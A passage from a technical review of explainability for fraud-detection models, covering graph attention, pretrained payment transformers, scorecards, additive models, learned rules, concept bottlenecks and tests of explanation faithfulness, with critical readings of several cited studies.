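Another difficulty is that the researchers apparently sampled laundering transfers whether or not the model had flagged them. At its best threshold, the basic model caught only 31% of such transfers. When it missed one, GNNExplainer was explaining why the transfer looked genuine to the model, and the ring would be the wrong explanation for that. The improved model caught 70%, which might be partly why its explanations matched the rings more often.

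### Attention based on fraud-specific links

Basing attention on a feature that investigators already understand can make it more meaningful. Uddin (2026), in *SCAFDS*, tried this on a simulated network of 8,103 US banks. Each link between two banks had a number measuring how often suspicious activity reports, which banks file with the authorities, occurred at both. The attention formula included this number, so an investigator could read a large weight as a sign that fraud was spreading between the two banks.

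Uddin reports a PR-AUC of 0.515, which was 15.9 points above the next-best graph network. Without the link feature, it was 0.249.

The way Uddin built the data makes it doubtful that this gain came from learning how fraud spreads. Uddin labelled the riskiest 15% of banks using their report rate, fraud rate and share of bad loans, then gave the network all three as features of each bank. A simple model should have recovered most of the labels from these features, yet the network without link features did little better than guessing, which would score 0.15. The link feature was the average of the two banks' report rates plus some noise, so it gave the network another copy of information used in the labels. The gain disappeared when Uddin shuffled the link features among pairs of banks, but shuffling would also have destroyed this copy, so the test couldn't show that the network had learned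 how fraud spreads.

*SCAFDS* also used attention over time as evidence for written reports. A statement about a customer's past behaviour counted as supported if any time step had a weight above 0.063, and every statement passed. With the four time steps Uddin describes, the largest weight is always at least 0.25, so no statement could have failed.

*Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its graph networks had near-perfect scores, but an audit traced most of their success to structural quirks of the data generator. An investigator might learn nothing about fraud from an explanation of such a network, even if the explanation were completely faithful.

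### Pretrained payment models

Payment companies now train transformers on huge transaction histories and then adapt them to fraud detection and other tasks. These models replace many readable columns with learned embeddings. *TREASURE* (2025), a Visa model, represents a merchant as a list of learned numbers, none of which means anything to an analyst. A bank can add up the attributions for these numbers to get the merchant's total share of the fraud score, but the total doesn't show what about the merchant raised the score.

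Attention weights in these models are hard to trace back to readable facts. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, uses one transformer for the features of a transaction, one for whole transactions and one for the sequence. A weight in the last transformer points to a past transaction, but the earlier transformers have already mixed that transaction's features. PRAGMA, a banking model that *CADENCE* (2026) describes, splits each event into a field name, a value and a time. Its weights can therefore point to a particular field, although they are still hard to trace through several layers.

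*TREASURE* includes visualisations of its embeddings, which let a developer check whether similar merchants are close together. This is a global explanation, so it doesn't show why the model raised a particular alert. *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings* (2026) initialises the embeddings from a language model's representation of text, such as the merchant's category, instead of from an arbitrary ID. Similar descriptions therefore start with similar embeddings, but training can move them apart.

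*TREASURE* learns by predicting sixteen attributes of a cardholder's next transaction, and a bank could show an analyst how a payment differed from the prediction. An explanation such as "The model predicted a purchase in the customer's home city" is easy to understand, but its value depends on how often the model is right. In the study of text-based embeddings, the ordinary ID-based model predicted the next city correctly 84.5% of the time, the merchant category 41.1% and the merchant 7.6%. A payment in an unexpected city might therefore be worth checking, but the merchant usually differs from the prediction. The comparison also may not explain the fraud score, which may depend on something other than the next-transaction prediction.

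*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters that Ant International tested on 30% of its platform's transactions between June and October 2026. The model reduced the loss rate by 38% compared with boosted trees. It applies attention separately to the histories of the user, card and device, to the fields of the current payment, and to links between users, then again to combine the payment's fields with the histories. Weights of 0.3 on a past payment and on a linked user are shares of different totals, so an analyst can't rank them together. The system also looks up graph embeddings computed before the payment arrives, so the weights on a user's links predate the payment.

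TreeSHAP can explain the boosted trees that this transformer outperformed, but the transformer itself would need a slower method such as KernelSHAP, which scores many altered copies of a payment. At the reported average of 47 milliseconds per request, scoring 2,000 copies one at a time would take over 90 seconds, while the whole decision has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Scoring copies in batches would be faster, and the delay may be acceptable for payments in a review queue. The copies could leave out whole fields or past payments, so that the explanation refers to things an analyst can check.

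## Models that can be read directly: scorecards, additive models, rules and concepts

A bank can avoid the extra work and the doubts that come with post-hoc explanations by choosing a model simple enough to read. A model is its own explanation only if the reader can see the actual calculation behind the score, follow it from start to finish, and understand what the inputs mean, so publishing the formula is not enough by itself.

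A logistic regression with 400 correlated features fails this test, although nothing in it is hidden:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{400} \beta_j x_j.$$

An analyst can't take in 400 terms in a minute, and correlation between features can make even a single term misleading. Suppose one feature counts a card's purchases in the last 24 hours and another counts them in the last 25. The two counts are nearly always equal, so weights of 0.4 and 0.4 give almost the same scores as weights of 3.0 and −2.2. An analyst who saw the second pair would conclude that purchases in the last 25 hours make fraud less likely.

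In a system of 300 rules, the number of rules needed to explain a decision depends on the payment and on how the rules are combined. If any matching rule raises an alert, that one rule fully explains the alert, however many others there are. In an ordered list, where the first match decides, a payment decided by rule 212 also depends on having failed to match the 211 rules above it. In both cases, an ordinary payment is approved because it matches none of the 300 rules, so the full explanation involves all of them.

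Rudin (2018) says in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. For tabular data, Rudin recommends models with few terms, because people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two.

### Scorecards

A scorecard is a small logistic regression converted into points that a person can add up. The developer divides each feature into ranges, fits a weight $\beta$ for each range, and rescales the weights. If 20 points are to double the odds of fraud, then

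$$\text{points} = \text{round}\Bigl(\frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\beta\Bigr).$$

Suppose an ordinary payment has fraud odds of 1 to 1,000, and every 20 points on a scorecard double those odds. A new device adds 40 points, a country mismatch 20, and an amount above $500 another 20. A payment with all three has 80 points, so its odds are 16 to 1,000. If the analyst learns that the customer is on holiday, they can subtract the 20 points for the mismatch and get exactly the score the model would have given without it. Subtracting a Shapley value is not guaranteed to give that score.

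The drawback of this simplicity is that a new device always multiplies the odds by four, whatever else is true of the payment. The ranges also make the score jump, since one more dollar can add 20 points.

### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, give the version that also includes pairs of features:

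$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

For fraud, $g$ is usually the log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a developer can plot, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map. In the earlier example of a bank that runs extra checks from $500, thieves favoured amounts just below the limit. The curve for the amount would climb towards $500 and then drop, a shape that a single weight can't express and a SHAP value doesn't reveal. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), which uses a small neural network for each curve, calls such plots "not just an explanation but an exact description" of the calculation.

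The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, learns a curve for each feature with boosted trees. Each small tree may use only one feature, and training cycles through the features repeatedly in very small steps, so their order hardly matters. The EBM then adds the pairs of features that improve the predictions most. This cycling tends to spread a shared signal over correlated features, so several overlapping purchase counts may each have a shallow curve even if together they matter a lot.

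The payment used to illustrate Shapley values shows how an additive model can miss the combined effect of features. It scored 0.80 because of a high amount, a new device and a country mismatch. An additive model that correctly scores payments with only one of these features would give this payment 0.37, and the merchant described earlier would approve it. Adding pair terms that correctly score every payment with two of the features would raise the score to 0.61, and the merchant would send the payment to an analyst. The model would need a term for all three features together to reach 0.80, where the merchant would refuse the payment automatically. In practice, training would spread the error over all these payments instead of leaving it on one.

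*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving a feature several curves, such as one for transaction amounts on known devices and another for amounts on new devices. On general classification datasets, the method closed a median of 31% of the gap between additive models and XGBoost.

### Rules learned from data

Investigators write fraud rules by hand, but software can also learn them. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, describe a rule learner that the fraud-detection company Feedzai designed for very low false positive rates. RIFF grows decision trees on one sample of payments and turns each path from the top of a tree to a leaf into a candidate rule. On a second sample, it looks for the set of rules $S$ that solves

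$$\max_S\ \text{TPR}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(S) \le \text{FPR}_{\max},$$

where TPR is recall and FPR the false positive rate. Finding the best set is impractical with many candidates. RIFF therefore keeps adding the rule with the highest precision among payments that no chosen rule has caught yet, until it reaches the limit.

Suppose rule X flags 30 frauds and 20 genuine payments, rule Y flags 25 and 25, and rule Z flags 20 and 30. RIFF picks X first because it has the highest precision, 60%. If X has already flagged 15 of Y's frauds but none of its genuine payments, Y would add only 10 frauds and 25 genuine payments, a precision of 29%. RIFF therefore picks Z next, whose precision is still 40%.

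Optimizing for precision can favor rules that stop almost no fraud. A rule that flags two frauds and no genuine payments has higher precision than all three of these rules.

On real payments, one version of RIFF needed an average of 3.4 rules, compared with 13 in a set that data scientists had tuned by hand. Martins and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be long, because a rule taken from deep in a decision tree includes every condition on the path to it.

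### Networks that predict an analyst's reasons

An analyst thinks in terms such as "suspicious delivery address", not in terms of 400 columns. A concept bottleneck model tries to use the same terms. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), one part of the model predicts the concepts and another predicts the outcome from them:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

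Suppose a model gives a payment 0.9 for "suspicious delivery", 0.7 for "suspicious device" and 0.2 for "high-speed ordering", and computes the log-odds of fraud as −4 + 3(0.9) + 1.5(0.7) + 2(0.2) = 0.15. The fraud score is 0.54. If an analyst finds that the delivery address is the customer's workplace and sets "suspicious delivery" to zero, the score falls to 0.07.

Concept labels are hard to get because payment records show whether a payment was fraudulent, but not which suspicions an analyst would have had. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) took the labels for Feedzai's model, JOEL, from an online retailer's existing rules. With specialists supervising, they made 300 links between rules and concepts. For example, they linked a rule about a user trying many cards in a week to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".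 They used these links to label 9.3 million payments automatically. Three fraud analysts then labelled another 1,561 by hand.

JOEL has five hidden layers, followed by a layer for the concepts and one for the fraud decision, and is trained to minimise the errors on both. At a 3% false positive rate, it caught 22.8% of frauds, compared with 20.0% for the best network that predicted fraud and concepts side by side. Balayan and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on fraud alone, so the effect of adding concepts on fraud detection is unknown.

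JOEL reproduced the rule-based labels well but not the analysts' labels. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Concept | Rule-based labels | Analysts' labels, before teaching | Analysts' labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
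| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Mean of all 12 concepts | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

"Teaching" means further training on 1,000 of the analysts' labels. Even after this training, the model did worse than guessing on all three reasons for approving a payment. Most alerts are false, so analysts need these reasons most often. One cause of the poor results is that the retailer's rules are designed to detect suspicious behaviour, and few describe a good customer. The analysts' labels are also an uncertain standard, because the three analysts were right about only 60% to 64% of payments in a small preliminary test.

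Later research at Feedzai tried to make better use of the few good labels. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021) compares two ways of training, one that uses the rule-based labels first and the analysts' labels afterwards, and one that mixes both in every batch. *DiConStruct* (2024) instead trains a separate concept model to imitate the score of an existing fraud model. This doesn't reduce the fraud model's accuracy, but the explanation is post hoc, and the model that makes the decision remains unreadable.

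Even in JOEL, only the last step is readable, because five hidden layers produce the concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit that predicts a concept may also carry other information. For example, a unit that predicts "suspicious address" could output 0.7 when the device is known and 0.9 when it is new. An analyst who set that concept to zero would also delete evidence about the device without knowing it. The masks in self-explaining graph models can carry hidden information in a similar way. Balayan and colleagues concede that their network may not use the meaning of its concepts.

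### The case for using only readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases (10% of them if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and the reader doesn't know which.

This is a strong objection to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME and *DiConStruct*. It is weaker against TreeSHAP, which calculates only how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It does so exactly, so its values can be correct without replacing the model. But those values don't show how the features combine, and Rudin also argues that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. For instance, heat maps of the parts of a dog photo that an image classifier used were almost the same for "Siberian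 husky" as for "transverse flute".

An imitation can also make the right predictions from the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could use race even if COMPAS didn't. An imitation of a fraud model could likewise attribute a high score to a customer's email domain when the fraud model had used the customer's device.

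Rudin also argues that people can't easily combine a black box's score with facts missing from the data, such as the customer being on holiday, and that a bank adding an explainer has two models to troubleshoot.

The benefits of readable models would not persuade a bank if the models missed many more frauds. Rudin argues that accuracy usually suffers little when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but the examples came from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk. People in those areas do not constantly change tactics to defeat the model, as fraudsters do.

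### What readable models lose on fraud data

Outside fraud detection, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBMs had an average ROC area of 0.919 over 40 datasets, compared with 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that EBMs did at least as well as XGBoost on loan data, and that 10 of the 86 features were enough.

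On fraud data, the answer changes with the dataset and the way researchers split it.

| Data | Measure | Boosted trees | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULB cards, cross-validated | F1 | 0.814 | 0.831 (EBM) |
| IEEE-CIS, split by time | PR-AUC | 0.478–0.489 | 0.407 (EBM) |
| Feedzai's real payments, split by time | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.531 | 0.382 (3.4 rules) |
| Simulated account fraud, split by time | Recall at 1% false positives | 0.252 | 0.184 (10.4 rules) |

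The ULB result, from Fazel and colleagues, is less favourable to EBMs than it looks. They compared the models on 18 features selected using the EBM. XGBoost caught more frauds (82% against 76%) at a lower precision (81% against 92%), so the difference in F1 partly reflects the models' different decision thresholds. In the same comparison, plain logistic regression had a ROC area of 0.979, between 0.977 for XGBoost and 0.983 for the EBM, so the ULB data apparently contain little that needs a complicated model.

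IEEE-CIS is a harder test. In *Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines with Concept–Raw Fusion* (2026), researchers at Konkuk University trained models on the earliest 70% of payments and tested them on the last 15%. Their best EBM had a PR-AUC 15% below XGBoost's and 17% below that of CatBoost, another boosted-tree model. The comparison probably exaggerates how much performance is lost by using a readable model, because the EBMs had no pair terms and used 71 columns instead of 154. However, XGBoost's scores made up 35% of the EBMs' training target, which helped them.

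Other results on IEEE-CIS also suggest that simple sums perform much worse than tree models. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) reports a PR-AUC of 0.414 for logistic regression and 0.696 for XGBoost. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that tree models clearly outperformed linear ones, though it did not split the data by time. There is still no time-ordered comparison between boosted trees and an EBM that uses pairwise interactions and all the columns.

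Martins and colleagues used real payment data with a fraud rate of 7%, so 100,000 payments would include 7,000 frauds. With 930 false alerts each, LightGBM would catch 3,717 frauds, the learned rule sets (averaging 3.4 rules) 2,674, and the hand-tuned rules 1,106. If a missed fraud costs three times the purchase, as the merchant described earlier assumed, and the average purchase is $100, choosing the learned rules over LightGBM would cost about $313,000. Replacing the hand-tuned rules with the learned rules would save about $470,000. RIFF learned from small samples of the training data, so a better rule learner might narrow the gap with LightGBM.

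Boosted trees are a good benchmark only if sequences and links add little. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) found that they added little on IEEE-CIS. With payments in time order, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.503, and the sequence and graph networks had between 0.353 and 0.393. The graph network did no better with its links than without them. This reverses the ranking in Uddin and Aziz's comparison, where the graph network led on held-out payments. Uddin attributes the higher scores in an earlier evaluation to its design, which included a random split, and has withdrawn that evaluation's results for the combined model.

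The result was the opposite on a large payment platform. In the first stage of Ant International's trial, from June to August 2026, Han and colleagues randomly assigned payments to three models for scoring, without acting on the scores. The 0.5% of payments that each model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of all fraud for the transformer, 16.5% for another neural network, and 7.4% for boosted trees. Visa reports that *TREASURE* detected abnormal behaviour 111% better than its production systems. Neither company reports results for an additive model. To match Ant's transformer, an additive model would have to catch about four times as many frauds as the boosted trees did.

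The amount of data may explain the difference. Uddin trained the networks from scratch on 354,324 payments, while Ant pretrained its model on its own transaction histories. On two groups of merchants, the pretrained model with a quarter of the labels outperformed the same network trained from scratch with all of them. Rudin's premise therefore seems reasonable for a small issuer with a good table of features, but doubtful for a platform with billions of payments.

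### Readable models with unreadable inputs

A bank can give a readable model some of the evidence in sequences and links by first turning it into columns. The bank model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has 87 such features, including counts and spending over the last hour, day and week. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) does the same for links, and the number of different senders to the receiving account ranked ninth in importance among its 79 columns. In the fraud ring described earlier, a scorecard could flag account A if it had a column counting "other accounts on this device with chargebacks", but somebody would have to think of that column beforehand.

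These columns take over some of the complexity that the model has lost. One of the 63 history features in the Konkuk study measures how unusual an amount is:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_e}{\hat\sigma_e + \epsilon},$$

where $a$ is the amount, $\mu_e$ and $\hat\sigma_e$ are the average and standard deviation of earlier amounts for customer $e$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A $92 purchase by someone who usually spends $50, with a standard deviation of $10, has a $z$ of 4.2. "Unusually large for this customer" sounds clear. But IEEE-CIS has no customer identifier, so the researchers defined a customer by two card fields, an address region and an email domain. Strangers who match on all four share a history, and the explanation may describe a customer who doesn't exist.

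The same study shows how much accuracy can depend on columns that nobody can interpret. With only the 63 history features, the EBM had a PR-AUC of 0.189. Adding the eight raw columns most useful to XGBoost raised it to 0.407, but many of the raw columns in IEEE-CIS are anonymised. The problem is worse in the ULB data, where even an exact explanation can be impossible to interpret. Fazel and colleagues show one for a payment with a fraud probability of 0.927, and its main reason is that V14, an anonymised column, was −3.46.

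### Fraudsters can learn the rules

*Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds and static rules are inadequate against fraudsters who keep changing tactics. A thief can work out a rule from the bank's decisions. If a bank refuses every internet purchase above some limit between $0 and $1,024, a thief can find the limit to the nearest dollar with ten test purchases, each halving the remaining range. A score that combines the amount with many other features is harder to work out this way because the cut-off amount differs from card to card, but thieves can still probe a complex model if it stays the same for long enough.

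Investigators can change readable rules as soon as they notice a new pattern, whereas retraining a model requires labels that may take days to arrive. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) keeps the trained fraud model unchanged and adds rules on top, which the bank can remove at any time. A language model proposes the rules from summaries of the fraud model's trees and SHAP values.

Suppose the trained model scores a payment at 480 out of 1,000 and one of these rules adds 60 points, taking it past a threshold of 500. The rule fully explains the 60 points, but the bank still needs a post-hoc method to explain the other 480. *Patching the Blind Spots* doesn't compare its rules with those of an ordinary rule learner, so it is unclear whether the language model is needed.

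## How to tell whether an explanation is true to the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to produce a score. Checking it requires comparing the explanation with the model. Testers often make three other comparisons instead, all of which can give good results even when the explanation is wrong about the model.

Suppose a bank's model scores a payment at 0.90 if the customer's email address is less than a day old and at 0.02 otherwise. The bank explains these scores with a simpler model trained to reproduce them. For privacy reasons, the developers left the email column out of the simpler model's data. Thieves who open new email accounts nearly always use new devices, so the simpler model gives "new device" as the main reason for every alert.

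| Property | What the tester compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | The scores with what the payments turned out to be | Good: most payments from day-old addresses are fraud |
| Plausibility | The explanation with an expert's view or the facts of the case | Good: the thief did use a new device |
| Stability | The explanation with a repeat of it | Good: every run gives "new device" |
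| Faithfulness | The explanation with the model | Bad: with a known device, the score is still 0.90 |

An explanation that attributes an alert to a new phone when the email address caused it can lead to a wrong decision. An analyst might call the number on file, hear that the customer has a new phone, and approve the payment without checking the email address.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong to an expert. An explanation that named the leaky account-balance columns in the PaySim data would baffle an investigator, even if the model relied on them.

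### Removing features and keeping them

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the payment and scoring it again. The two standard measures, in the form that Uddin gives them, are

$$C_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f(b_T,\, x_R)\bigr], \qquad S_k = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f(x_T,\, b_R)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the payment, $T$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest attributions, and $R$ is the rest. The values in $b$ come from random background payments and stand in for the features that the tester removes. Comprehensiveness, $C_k$, is the drop in the score after removing the top $k$ features. Sufficiency, $S_k$, is the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency.

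The payment used earlier to illustrate Shapley values scores 0.80. The new device has the largest attribution, followed by the high amount and the country mismatch.

| Features in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| New device and high amount | 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| All three | 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 | 0 |

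The payment scores 0.10 without the new device, and also when the new device is the only unusual feature. The new device is therefore necessary for the high score but far from sufficient.

A good explanation can have low comprehensiveness. The additive model with the same attributions for this payment has a comprehensiveness of only 0.345 for the new device, because each feature adds a fixed amount. The attributions are exact for both models, and no other single feature would have a higher comprehensiveness in either. Testers therefore often compare the result with the effect of removing randomly chosen features. In the original model, removing one of the three features at random lowers the score by 0.57 on average, and removing the one with the highest Shapley value lowers it by 0.13 more.

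The measures also depend only on which features are in the top $k$, not on the size of their attributions or on whether they raised or lowered the score. Duplicate columns can distort the results too. If a model counts a device as new when either of two identical columns is positive, removing one column doesn't change the model's output. An explanation that lists only that column therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the model uses it.

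To compare models, Uddin divides both measures by the difference between the payment's score and the background's. For the new device, this gives 0.70/0.78, or 0.90. But Uddin works in log-odds, and on that scale the result for the same payment is 0.68.

### Payments that could not exist

The main objection to these tests is that removing features can create payments unlike any real one. As with interventional SHAP, a card may end up with more purchases in the last hour than in the last day. The model's score might then drop because the combination is strange, not because evidence was removed. Uddin accepts this and calls the test scores "sensitivity proxies, not causal evidence". *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that feature-removal measures have "severe limitations" for judging the faithfulness of SHAP or LIME.

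The model has to score whatever it receives, so its score for an impossible payment is still a fact about the model. But it isn't what an analyst wants to know, since the model will never receive such a payment at checkout.

Another method is to draw the replacement values only from real payments that match the remaining features. This avoids impossible combinations, but a feature looks unimportant if the remaining features reveal its value. A tester could also retrain the model without the removed features. The altered payments would then resemble the new model's training data, but the test would no longer assess the model the bank uses.

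The most practical reply is to compare the explanation's features with random ones. Replacing random features also creates strange payments, so strangeness alone shouldn't give the explanation's features a large lead. But most random columns matter little to the model, so strange values in them have little effect, which makes random columns easy to beat. A list of the ten columns that matter most overall, the same for every payment, would presumably beat them too. A harder and more useful test would be whether a payment's explanation beats that fixed list.

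Direct evidence also shows that measures of faithfulness can be wrong. Uddin and Aziz cite a study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which widely used measures deviated by about 30% from the correct values. In the graph experiments described earlier, explanations that the researchers knew were wrong still passed some measures.

With LIME, a tester can also measure how closely its linear model matches the fraud model's scores near the payment. If the match is poor, the explanation is unreliable. A good match is weaker evidence, because the linear model can reproduce the scores using the wrong features, as in the email example. A developer can also build a model designed to mislead an explainer, and *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) describes LIME as vulnerable to adversarial manipulation.

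### One study, two sets of conclusions

The most detailed test of SHAP on fraud models uses the 590,540 payments of the IEEE-CIS data, and its two versions, both from 2026, reach different conclusions. In the April version, Uddin and Aziz explained four models, each with a different SHAP method. To measure stability, they drew 30 samples of 200 test payments, ranked the features by importance in each sample, and computed Kendall's W:

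$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_i - \bar R\bigr)^2}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of rankings, $n$ is the number of features, $R_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s ranks, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. Suppose the device ranks first, the amount second and the country third in two samples, and the device and the amount swap places in a third. The sums are 4, 5 and 9, so $W$ is 0.78, compared with 1 for identical rankings.

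| Model, April version | SHAP method | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | KernelSHAP, on embeddings | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.99 |
| Transformer | GradientSHAP | 0.51 |
| LSTM | DeepSHAP | 0.50 |

Uddin and Aziz concluded that the explanations of XGBoost and the graph network were stable enough for regulatory documents, but that the LSTM's were not. They also ran KernelSHAP on the LSTM for 200 payments, and the feature ranking from KernelSHAP had a correlation of only 0.49 with DeepSHAP's. Both methods approximate Shapley values, so their rankings should have been nearly the same if both had worked well with comparable background data.

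The graph network's perfect result has no practical value for an analyst, because Uddin and Aziz applied KernelSHAP to the 64 numbers in the network's embeddings rather than to the payment's own columns. The result means that "dimension 17" is reliably more important than "dimension 40", but neither corresponds to anything an analyst could check.

Even with readable features, a high W would not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. A program that listed every payment's features in alphabetical order would get a W of 1. TreeSHAP also always returns the same values for the same payment, so its W of 0.99 only shows that 200 payments were enough to estimate the average ranking.

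Uddin and Aziz's April figures for faithfulness are hard to trust. They defined sufficiency the other way round, as the performance that remains when the model sees only the top features. The LSTM scored 0.49 with five features, −0.001 with ten and 0.65 with fifteen. The table labels these scores as ROC areas, which can't be negative, but the note below it describes them as changes in probability. They also criticise the LSTM's 0.49 as close to chance, although XGBoost scored 0.50.

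In the revised version, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin split the data by time and built the features from earlier payments only. All four models were also explained on the same 445 columns and the same scale, using 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 genuine payments from the test period. Uddin used TreeSHAP for XGBoost and GradientSHAP for the three neural networks. The next table gives the faithfulness measures for the fraudulent payments, as a share of the total difference from the background.

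| Revised version | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top 10 (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Sufficiency, top 10 (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| W across three retrained models | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| W across samples of 500 payments | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overlap of top 10 after adding slight noise | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

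In the revision, the LSTM's explanations went from the least stable to the most stable. Uddin states that the earlier finding does not hold, and these figures should replace it. The reason for the change is unclear, because the revision uses a different SHAP method, larger samples and newly trained models. Two runs of GradientSHAP on the LSTM with different background payments correlated at about 0.99, which suggests that DeepSHAP may have caused some of the earlier instability. Uddin has also dropped the fixed cut-offs for W, which seems right because a bank could pass or fail the same model by choosing a different SHAP method.

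All four models passed the comparison with random features. Replacing ten random columns removed about 2% of the effect, while replacing the ten columns from the explanation removed 36% to 56%. Even for XGBoost, an analyst who reads the top ten reasons sees only about half of what produced the score. The neural networks may have lower figures because their explanations are worse, or because the networks spread their decisions over more columns, in which case any list of ten would capture less of the effect.

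Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to alerts. Uddin picked the 1,000 frauds at random, and XGBoost caught only 44% of the frauds in the test period at its chosen threshold, so probably more than half of the 1,000 never raised an alert. The explanations of the LSTM and the transformer also cover only the current payment and hold the card's history fixed, although earlier events accounted for 59% of the score in the account-takeover model that Bento and colleagues studied.

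The last row of the table shows that about two of the ten features in each XGBoost explanation changed when Uddin added random noise to the continuous columns, equal to 1% of their normal spread. This could be a fault in the explanations, or the model's behaviour could have changed too, because a tree model's score moves in steps. If a tree splits at $500, payments of $499 and $501 can get different scores for different reasons, and a faithful explanation has to change with them. To find out whether the instability is a fault, a tester would have to check whether the model's behaviour had changed as well.

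### When explainers disagree

In the experiment with the merchant's analysts, Jesus and colleagues used three methods to explain the same fraud model's scores, and each method listed six features per payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their features, LIME and SHAP 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. So an analyst who switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter would have seen four or five new reasons out of six for the same score.

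Some of this disagreement is legitimate. LIME estimates how the score responds to changes near the payment, whereas SHAP and TreeInterpreter divide the difference between the score and an average among the features. Two lists can differ and both be faithful, as long as the reader knows what each one measures. But SHAP and TreeInterpreter measure nearly the same thing, and their lists still shared only about three features, probably in part because TreeInterpreter uses a single order of features.

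LIME's lists also varied little from payment to payment. Its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. This repetition may be faithful if the model relies on that feature every time, but it gives an analyst little information about an individual payment.

Explanations of different models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the models. In April, Uddin and Aziz found slightly negative correlations, from −0.03 to −0.20, between the feature rankings of the LSTM, the transformer and XGBoost. Their revision used the same columns and scale for all the models, and the correlations between models were 0.50 to 0.96. The April comparison apparently included only features in at least one model's top 30. That alone lowers the correlations, because it leaves out the features that are unimportant in every model.

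In an analysis planned only after the main results were known, Uddin tested whether disagreement between explanations could warn a bank that a score is wrong. The explanations of XGBoost and the LSTM agreed slightly more on frauds that XGBoost caught than on frauds it missed. A randomly chosen caught fraud had higher agreement than a randomly chosen missed one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the 2,880 payments where the two models reached different decisions, XGBoost was more likely to be right when agreement was higher. The April ensemble was built on the opposite assumption and gave the LSTM more weight as agreement rose above zero.

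### Artificial frauds in the background data

Because fraud is rare, many researchers add artificial frauds before they train a model. The usual technique, SMOTE, takes a real fraud $x_i$, finds a similar fraud $x_j$, and creates a new one somewhere between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

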